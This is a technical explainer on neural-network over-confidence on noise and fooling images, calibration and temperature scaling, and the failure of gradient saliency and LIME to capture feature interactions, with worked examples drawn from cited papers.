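# Why neural networks are over-confident on nonsensical inputs, and why gradient saliency and LIME miss interactions

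## Confidence, gradients and interactions

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. People deciding whether to rely on a prediction usually look at the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the predicted class, and at an explanation, often a heatmap that colours each word or pixel by a score for its importance. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have found that confidence can stay high on inputs that mean nothing to a person, and that common methods for computing heatmaps misrepresent predictions that depend on several features together.

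Neural networks can be over-confident on nonsensical inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) cut a question about Nikola Tesla down to the single word "did". A reading-comprehension model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Heatmaps can also miss interactions between words. A heatmap for "this movie was not bad" scores "not" and "bad" separately, although the meaning depends on the pair. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) ran two sentiment classifiers on this sentence. DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, classed it as positive with 98.2% confidence, but a convolutional network trained from scratch classed it as negative with 97.6% confidence. They then measured the joint effects of word pairs. The joint effect of "not" and "bad" raised DistilBERT's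 score, while the convolutional network had mostly picked up negative pairs such as "movie" and "bad".

Gradient saliency and LIME are popular first-order attribution methods, which give each feature, such as a word, one score and treat the scores as adding up. Gradient saliency scores each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

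### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67. If every logit triples, to 6, 3 and 0, the prediction stays the same but the confidence rises to 0.95. The prediction depends only on which logit is largest, but the confidence also depends heavily on the scale of the logits, which can grow without the predictions becoming more accurate.

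Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, so a network that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses has to divide all its probability among those three even when the picture shows static. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) attributes part of the trouble with unfamiliar inputs to this "closed nature" of softmax, and proposes a replacement, OpenMax, with an extra class for the unknown. An ordinary softmax can still represent uncertainty by giving each of the three classes a third, but whether it does so on static depends on training.

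### What the training loss covers

Training adjusts the network's weights so as to lower a loss, and for classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$ the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A probability of 0.5 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, and 0.99 gives 0.01. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce, so there is always room to reduce it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network already classifying almost all its training examples correctly can lower the loss further by becoming more confident about them.

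To explain this over-confidence, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, treated the logits as a vector with a direction and a length. Stretching the vector never changes the predicted class, but it lowers the loss on a correctly classified example. In a network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average length grew during training, both for the photographs and for pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They then trained the same architecture with the length held constant and compared the two methods, using a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Averaged over six datasets, 49.5% of unfamiliar images also passed with ordinary cross-entropy, compared with 15.7% with constant length. This is fairly direct evidence that the growth of the logits causes a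 good part of the over-confidence, at least in networks of this size.

The loss also doesn't constrain a network's predictions on noise, because it is an average over labelled examples and an image of noise has no label. Two networks that make the same predictions on every training example have the same loss, however much they differ on noise. Cross-entropy is a "proper" loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. This property applies to the population of inputs that the training data represent, and an input that belongs to no class has no true probability to match. Feng and colleagues similarly explain that their model does not lower its confidence on nonsensical questions because nobody trained it to.

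The loss does not determine confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so that confidence need not be high. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, collected results on how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. Plain softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99%. Pearce and colleagues agree that a softmax layer in isolation does not become less confident far from the training data. They attribute this separation to the layers below it, which learn to respond to the distinguishing features of the training classes and tend to respond more weakly, or in unusual combinations, when those features are missing. A score of 75% still allows many confident mistakes, and these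 results are averages over ordinary image collections, so they do not cover inputs that someone has searched for or constructed.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence belongs to a single prediction. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Calibration is the agreement between the two over many inputs: of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8, about eighty should be right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

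$$P(\text{prediction is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

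The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, Guo and colleagues measured an error of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for LeNet, a much older five-layer network. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

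That result does not hold for neural networks in general, though it is often quoted as if it did. Błasiok and colleagues note that many later image classifiers and language models were well calibrated straight from training. They prove that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its output probabilities would much reduce its loss on new data. The networks of 2017 fitted small datasets so completely that their training loss fell well below their test loss, whereas networks trained on very large datasets have similar training and test losses. Calibration is measured only on the inputs in the test set, so a well-calibrated network can still be 99% confident about an image of static.

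Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three kinds of confidence in language models: the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens (words or pieces of words), the confidence it states when prompted, and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly in another. They also report that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to damage calibration. None of the nine recent model reports they looked at, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives a calibration result.

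Independent tests of stated confidence give mixed results. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found models overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, but the observed rate was 0.103. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 four-choice questions and scored the squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Five models did worse than they would have by always stating 25%. But on the 50 questions whose answers a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, the stronger models stated probabilities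 of about 25%. Below, confidence means the probability a model assigns to its answer, unless specified as stated confidence.

### The gradient and the Hessian

The second problem, about explanations, starts from a standard piece of calculus. Let $f(x)$ be one output of the network, say the logit for "positive", and let $d$ be a small change to the input. The Taylor expansion approximates the new output from derivatives at the old input:

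$$f(x+d) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, d_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\, d_i d_j$$

The first sum is the first-order term. Its coefficients form the gradient, which has one number per feature, and a gradient heatmap displays these numbers. The second sum is the second-order term. Its coefficients form the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of features. An off-diagonal entry measures how the effect of feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. If all the off-diagonal entries are zero everywhere, $f$ is a sum of separate functions of single features, and it makes sense to give each feature its own score. The product $f = x_1 x_2$ is the simplest function for which separate scores don't make sense. At the point (0, 0), both entries of the gradient are zero, so a heatmap would be blank, but raising both features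 to 1 raises the output by 1.

Feng and colleagues make the same point about text. A heatmap suggests that the model takes a weighted sum of the words, which is true only of linear models. The Hessian also determines how quickly the gradient changes with the input, so a heatmap can change a lot after an edit that barely changes the prediction. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity.

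Many networks use ReLU, max(0, x), as their only nonlinearity. Their logits are therefore piecewise affine, which means the output surface consists of flat faces that meet at creases. Every second derivative is zero on a flat face, so the Hessian shows no interactions there even when the features have a joint effect.

### Interaction between two words

Words are either there or not, so for text it is easier to use differences than derivatives. Let $v$ be the model's score with some words present and the others blanked out. The interaction between two words is

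$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, build on this quantity as the discrete counterpart of a second derivative. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, derive it from the effect of the first word with the second present, $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{second})$, and its effect with the second absent, $v(\text{first}) - v(\text{neither})$. The interaction is the first effect minus the second. For small numerical steps, dividing it by the product of the two step sizes approximates the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian. It also measures interactions over large steps, including steps that cross the creases in a ReLU network. For example, if each feature in ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is either −1 or 1, the output is 2 when both are 1 and 0 in the other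 three cases, so the interaction is 2.

A toy sentiment score for "not bad" shows what is lost by giving each word a single number. The last column gives the least-squares fit, over the four cases, of a model with a constant and one weight per word.

| Words present | Score v | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.875 |
| "not" alone | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| "bad" alone | −2 | −1.125 |
| both | +1 | 0.125 |

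The interaction is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) + 0 = 3.5, which is the difference between the phrase's score of +1 and the −2.5 obtained by adding the two words' separate scores. The word "bad" lowers the score by 2 alone but raises it by 1.5 after "not", so the sign of its importance depends on the other word. Leave-one-out importance, the fall in the score when one word is removed, is 3 for "not" and 1.5 for "bad". These sum to 4.5, but the phrase scores only 1 above the empty text.

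The additive fit with the smallest total squared error gives "not" a weight of 1.25 and "bad" a weight of −0.25. These sum to 1, the correct total, and a heatmap of them would look sensible. But removing "bad" lowers the score from +1 to −0.5, whereas a reader who trusted the heatmap would expect a slight rise. The fit is off by 0.875 on each of the four scores, which is a quarter of the interaction.

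Trained models show such effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested a convolutional sentiment model on the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" and found that the interaction from the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in score. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) applies nearly the same subtraction to phrases such as "isn't a bad film" in an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. It subtracts the scores of the negation and of what it negates from the score of the whole phrase.

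The interaction value depends on choices that the formula leaves open. One is what to substitute for an absent word. Dhamdhere and colleagues zero out its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. In a longer sentence, the four scores also depend on which other words remain. The sign is easy to misread too. In a scathing review, "bad" and "awful" can have a positive interaction because together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects. The pair is still negative, so Tsang and colleagues object to showing users interaction values as if they were sentiment.

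## Confident predictions on noise and the first explanations, 2014–2017

In December 2014 two groups reported that image classifiers give high confidence to images with no recognisable content. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested random noise and argued that networks fail on it because they behave too much like linear functions. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that maximised the classifiers' confidence.

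### Random noise

A rubbish example is an input that a person would put in none of the classes but that a model classifies with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues tested for these by generating 10,000 noise images, with every pixel drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They gave the images to several classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. They repeated the test on a CIFAR-10 network with 1,000 noise images.

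| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes/no output per digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Maxout networks are deep networks whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Softmax regression is a linear model followed by a softmax, so its over-confidence on nonsensical inputs shows that the problem doesn't require depth. An RBF (radial basis function) network responds only to inputs close to certain centre points.

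The network with separate outputs could have rejected all ten digits, because its probabilities don't have to sum to one. It still made errors on 68% of the noise images, so softmax's requirement that probabilities sum to one explains only part of the over-confidence. The maxout network's false positives on MNIST were also unevenly distributed, with 45.3% classified as 5s and none as 8s.

This noise was a fairly extreme input. The same paper's adversarial experiments used MNIST pixel values from 0 to 1, and on that scale about two thirds of the noise values would lie outside the range of any real image. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network that made no errors on Gaussian noise and was no worse on digits. But it failed again when they moved the noise one small step along the sign of the gradient, so the training had not fixed the general problem.

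### The linear explanation

Their explanation starts from a related failure. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, which a network nevertheless assigns to a different class. A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input gives

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

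Suppose no input may change by more than $\epsilon$. The score rises most if every input moves by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each input then adds $\epsilon$ times the size of its weight. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the total rise is $\epsilon m n$, which keeps growing with $n$ even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed.

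For example, in a two-class model with 1,000 inputs and weights of +0.1 or −0.1, an image with a score of −2 has a 0.119 probability of belonging to the positive class. If each input changes by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score, each change adds only 0.005, but together they add 5, which raises the score to 3 and the probability to 0.95. With 10 inputs, the same procedure would add 0.05 to the score and raise the probability only to 0.125. If the 1,000 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.16.

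For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

This "fast gradient sign method" approximates the function by its first-order Taylor expansion. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the mistakes. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" took the success of such a crude method as evidence that deep networks are close to linear. It argued that this should be expected, because people design units such as ReLU to behave linearly so that networks are easier to train.

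The same reasoning applies to rubbish examples, because a linear score grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. In the model above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically gives a score about 3.2 away from zero, which means a confidence of about 0.96 in one class or the other. Doubling the noise doubles the score and raises the confidence to 0.998. A later theorem on ReLU networks states this precisely for very distant inputs.

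The RBF network behaves differently because its response fades with distance. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. It was also a weak classifier, with an average confidence of 60.6% on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper versions, but every model whose response faded enough to resist adversarial changes had a high error rate on its training data.

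### Fooling images found by search

Nguyen and colleagues studied LeNet, trained on MNIST, and AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Their main method was an evolutionary search that keeps the best image so far for each class, picks one at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. If the network gives the new image higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's current best, the new image replaces the old one.

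They searched with two representations of an image. The direct version starts from random pixels and mutates them independently, so its results look like static. The indirect version evolves a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns. On MNIST, both reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the direct version reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though it found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. The indirect version reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

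They also used gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise. They computed the derivative of one class's probability with respect to every pixel, changed the pixels in the direction that raised that probability, and repeated this until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were again mostly unrecognisable.

Goodfellow and colleagues considered the evolutionary search overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they took random noise and added a small multiple of the gradient of the desired class's probability. One step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% for airplanes. The direct search's weak results on ImageNet suggest they were right to make that exception, at least when the goal is a fooling image for a particular class.

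The patterned images shared features with the objects the networks labeled them as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Many images repeated the same element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks rely on low- and middle-level features more than on the overall structure of an object. Some of these features are common to different networks. Images evolved for one ImageNet network got the same label 64.4% of the time from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. But both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images, so the extreme confidence was mostly specific to one network.

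Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier learns only boundaries between classes. In a high-dimensional space, the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that training images occupy, so an image deep inside the region can get high confidence without resembling any training image. They suggested that a generative model might be harder to fool because it also estimates how probable the input itself is. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one generative classifier on adversarial digits, and it misclassified 97.5% of them. This is evidence against generative training as a general cure, but they did not report testing the classifier on rubbish examples.

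Nguyen and colleagues then tried adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class. On MNIST, they trained a series of 15 networks, each with images that had fooled the earlier ones. By the end, the extra class held about a quarter of the training images, but the search still found images that the last network classified with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, they added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Without this imbalance, the extra class did not prevent fooling.

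The success on ImageNet was probably narrower than the drop suggests. The retrained network put 45 of 70 new patterned images into the fooling class, although people had bred those images to look recognisable. So the network had learned to detect the style of image this search produces. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this style is easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why the remedy failed on MNIST.

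### Evidence for and against the linear explanation

If networks produce rubbish examples because they are too linear, a strongly nonlinear network should produce fewer. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, tested this on MNIST. Their network stores 2,000 learned patterns and computes the overlap between each pattern and the image, which is a weighted sum of the pixels. Each pattern then contributes a difference of two powers to a class's score:

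$$F(a + c) - F(a - c), \qquad F(x) = x^k \text{ for } x \ge 0 \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $a$ is essentially the overlap and $c$ is the pattern's weight for the class. When $k = 2$ and both arguments are positive, the difference is $4ac$, which is linear in the overlap. Krotov and Hopfield treat this network as equivalent to one with ReLUs. For larger $k$ and small $c$, the difference is roughly $2kc\,a^{k-1}$. At $k = 30$, halving the overlap divides the pattern's contribution by about 500 million, so only the closest matches contribute much.

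They started from Gaussian noise and followed the gradient towards each digit until the image stopped changing. The results were speckled noise for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, but recognisable digits for $k = 20$ and $k = 30$. The $k = 2$ network classified the noise images generated from it with an average confidence of 98.5%. On the same images, the $k = 20$ and $k = 30$ networks had a confidence of about 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. All the networks had similar error rates on ordinary digits, between 1.4% and 1.8%.

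This supports the linear explanation, but as $k$ grows, the stored patterns also change from features shared by several digits to prototypes of whole digits, and that change could explain the result too. When Krotov and Hopfield replaced the ReLUs in ordinary networks with higher-power activation functions, the networks did better on adversarial examples than ReLU networks but worse than the associative memories. They tested only on MNIST and used no convolutional layers.

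Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise the main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The numerical example above kept the original score at −2 while the number of inputs rose from 10 to 1,000. They point out that the original score, $w \cdot x$, also grows in proportion to $n$ if the new weights and pixels resemble the old ones. The ratio of the change to the original score then stays the same, so adding dimensions does not make the score easier to reverse.

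To check this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about 51 times as many, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and both needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel to fail on 99% of the digits. Enlarging a picture adds pixels but hardly any information, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the additional inputs carry information of their own.

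They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Images in one class have a black right half, images in the other have a white right half, and the left half is always noise. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so its output changes only if the right half is changed from black to white, and a person would then agree with the new output. Linearity is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples. They instead attribute adversarial examples to a boundary that tilts along directions in which the training images barely vary. This tilt reduces accuracy very little, but it can bring the boundary very close to the images.

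Later measurements also count against the assumption that networks are nearly linear around real images. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed exactly where a piecewise-linear network changes slope along a line from an image to its adversarial copy. The line crossed many linear regions, and the gradients along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were more linear, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity caused the vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not been more robust.

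These objections concern small changes near real images. They weaken the account of rubbish examples much less, because that account needs only that scores keep growing far from the data. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white classifier has no adversarial examples, but it would give an extreme score to an image whose right half was ten times brighter than white. Noise within the normal pixel range would fall near its decision boundary, because a right half of noise averages to grey. So even for a linear model, confidence on noise depends on the weights and on how large the noise is.

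### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues addressed over-confidence on ordinary test images. For $N$ predictions in $M = 15$ confidence bins, the expected calibration error described earlier is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_b|}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

where $|B_b|$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 48 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 22 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

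Guo and colleagues tracked the test error and test loss of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 as it kept lowering its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme. Both measures dropped after the learning rate was cut at epoch 250. The test loss then began to rise again, while the test error continued to fall from 29% to 27%. The network was choosing the correct class more often even as its probability estimates got worse. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but they did not claim that these factors caused the poor calibration.

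Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

They chose the $T$ that gave the lowest cross-entropy on held-out validation images. With $T = 3$, the logits 6, 3 and 0 from the earlier example go back to 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.67 with no change in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error of the 110-layer network fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which multiplied the logits by a full matrix, overfitted the validation images and raised the error to 25.5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective method to apply after training.

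Temperature scaling may not lower confidence on noise much, because Guo and colleagues choose $T$ using validation images that they assume come from the same distribution as the test images, so noise does not affect the choice. Consider a ten-class network that gives a photograph a top logit of 4 and a noise image a top logit of 12, with all other logits at 0. Its confidence is 0.86 on the photograph and 0.9999 on the noise. If $T = 2$ fits the validation images best, confidence drops to 0.45 on the photograph but only to 0.98 on the noise. A larger $T$ would lower the confidence on noise further but make the network under-confident on photographs.

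Krotov and Hopfield's experiment shows this in practice. They set the steepness of their softmax, which plays the role of $1/T$, so that an output exactly on target would get 98.5% confidence, roughly the accuracy on test digits. The $k = 2$ network still gave its rubbish images 98.5% confidence, the maximum possible at that setting.

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models and found that the most accurate recent ones, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated on ordinary images. Model size and the amount of pre-training did not fully explain their better calibration, and Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters. Calibration still got worse on corrupted photographs, though more slowly in the newer models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that newer vision models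 tend to be under-confident on ordinary data. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most models that answer questions about images overstate their confidence when they express it in words, with OpenAI's o3 as an exception.

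## Saliency maps and LIME as linear explanations, 2013–2017

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network's gradient to explain its predictions, a year before the fast gradient sign method used a similar gradient to fool networks. Both methods treat the network as a linear function near the input. By 2017, researchers had developed several more ways of scoring features, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. All of them give each feature one number, but some count an interaction, the joint effect of two features, twice or not at all, while others divide it between the features.

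### Gradients as importance scores

In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. To get similar weights from a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues took the first-order Taylor expansion of the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ around the image $I_0$:

$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation computes every entry of $w$ in a single backward pass through the network. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value among the derivatives for its three colour channels. Because the map keeps only absolute values, it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

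Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as background, then used the colours of the two groups to outline the object. Their error was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, but they had trained their network only on image labels, not object positions. This is good evidence that derivatives tend to be large on the object. But a map can locate an object without showing which of its parts must appear together for the network to recognise it.

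For $f = x_1 x_2$, the derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other feature, so the saliency map is blank at (0, 0). Gradients can also miss the effect of a single feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

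Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that image maps improved substantially when they multiplied each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$s_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This "gradient times input" is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), both scores are 1. Each is correct on its own, because setting either feature to zero removes the whole output. But the scores sum to 2 while the output is 1, so the sum counts the joint effect twice. For a product of ten features, all equal to 1, the scores sum to 10.

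In the same paper, Shrikumar and colleagues generated 200-letter DNA sequences and trained a convolutional network to recognise those that contained two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. The other sequences contained only one of the patterns, so the network had to use the combination. On a correctly classified sequence that they plotted, gradient times input missed GATA. They attribute this to units such as ReLUs, whose gradient is zero when they are inactive, even though their inactivity can affect the prediction. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, and it highlighted both patterns.

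### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out importance replaces the derivative with an actual deletion:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without feature } i)$$

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one part of an image at a time and recorded the classifier's output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky applied the same idea to text in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016). They objected that gradient saliency assumes the score is a linear combination of the features. Instead, they erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

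Some words had negative scores, which means that the model did better without them. For a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review. "Best" scored −0.80 in a negative review joking that low expectations were the best way to enjoy the film. Li and colleagues attribute these errors to context that reverses or cancels the word's usual sentiment. They could find the words from the scores, but had to read the sentences to see that the problem was how the words combined with their context.

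For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), leave-one-out gives both features a score of 1, as gradient times input does. Leave-one-out fails differently when either of two features is enough to produce the full output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero. The gradient is also zero, even though removing both inputs lowers the output to 0.

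This kind of redundancy affected the experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. One comparison method repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the prediction. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because changing a single feature often has no effect on a tree's prediction. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a second method, which searches for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction. Such a set can include redundant words, though it doesn't give each word a score.

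### LIME

LIME removes many features at once and fits a linear model to the results. To explain one prediction, it works as follows:

1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies of the input. For each copy, choose at random how many components to keep and then which ones. Delete the other words, or turn the other patches grey.
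3. Run the network on each copy $z$ and record the probability $f(z)$ of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original $x$:

$$\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

5. Choose at most $K$ components with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then fit a linear model $g$ to those components by minimising the weighted squared error:

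$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which components the copy keeps. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any classifier. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. An image prediction from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

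The toy scores for "not bad" had an interaction of 3.5. The equally weighted linear fit gave coefficients of 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", and every residual had a magnitude of 0.875. The squared residuals sum to 3.06, compared with 4.69 for the squared deviations of the scores from their mean, so the fit explains only about 35% of the variation in the scores (R² ≈ 0.35).

LIME's closeness weights would change these numbers. Suppose that each missing word multiplies the weight of a copy by $a$, so the four cases have weights 1, $a$, $a$ and $a^2$. Each coefficient is then the effect of the word alone plus a share of the interaction:

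$$w_{\text{not}} = -0.5 + \frac{3.5}{1+a}, \qquad w_{\text{bad}} = -2 + \frac{3.5}{1+a}$$

| Weight multiplier a | "not" | "bad" | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| close to 0 | 3 | 1.5 | close to 1 |

The coefficient of "bad" changes from negative to positive when $a$ falls below 0.75, although the model stays the same. As $a$ approaches zero, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores, and R² approaches 1 because the empty text no longer affects the fit. A good fit in a very small neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence that the words act separately.

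Ribeiro and colleagues warned that when a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested estimating the explanation's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the user the estimate. An R² of 0.35, for example, would give the user reason to distrust the explanation.

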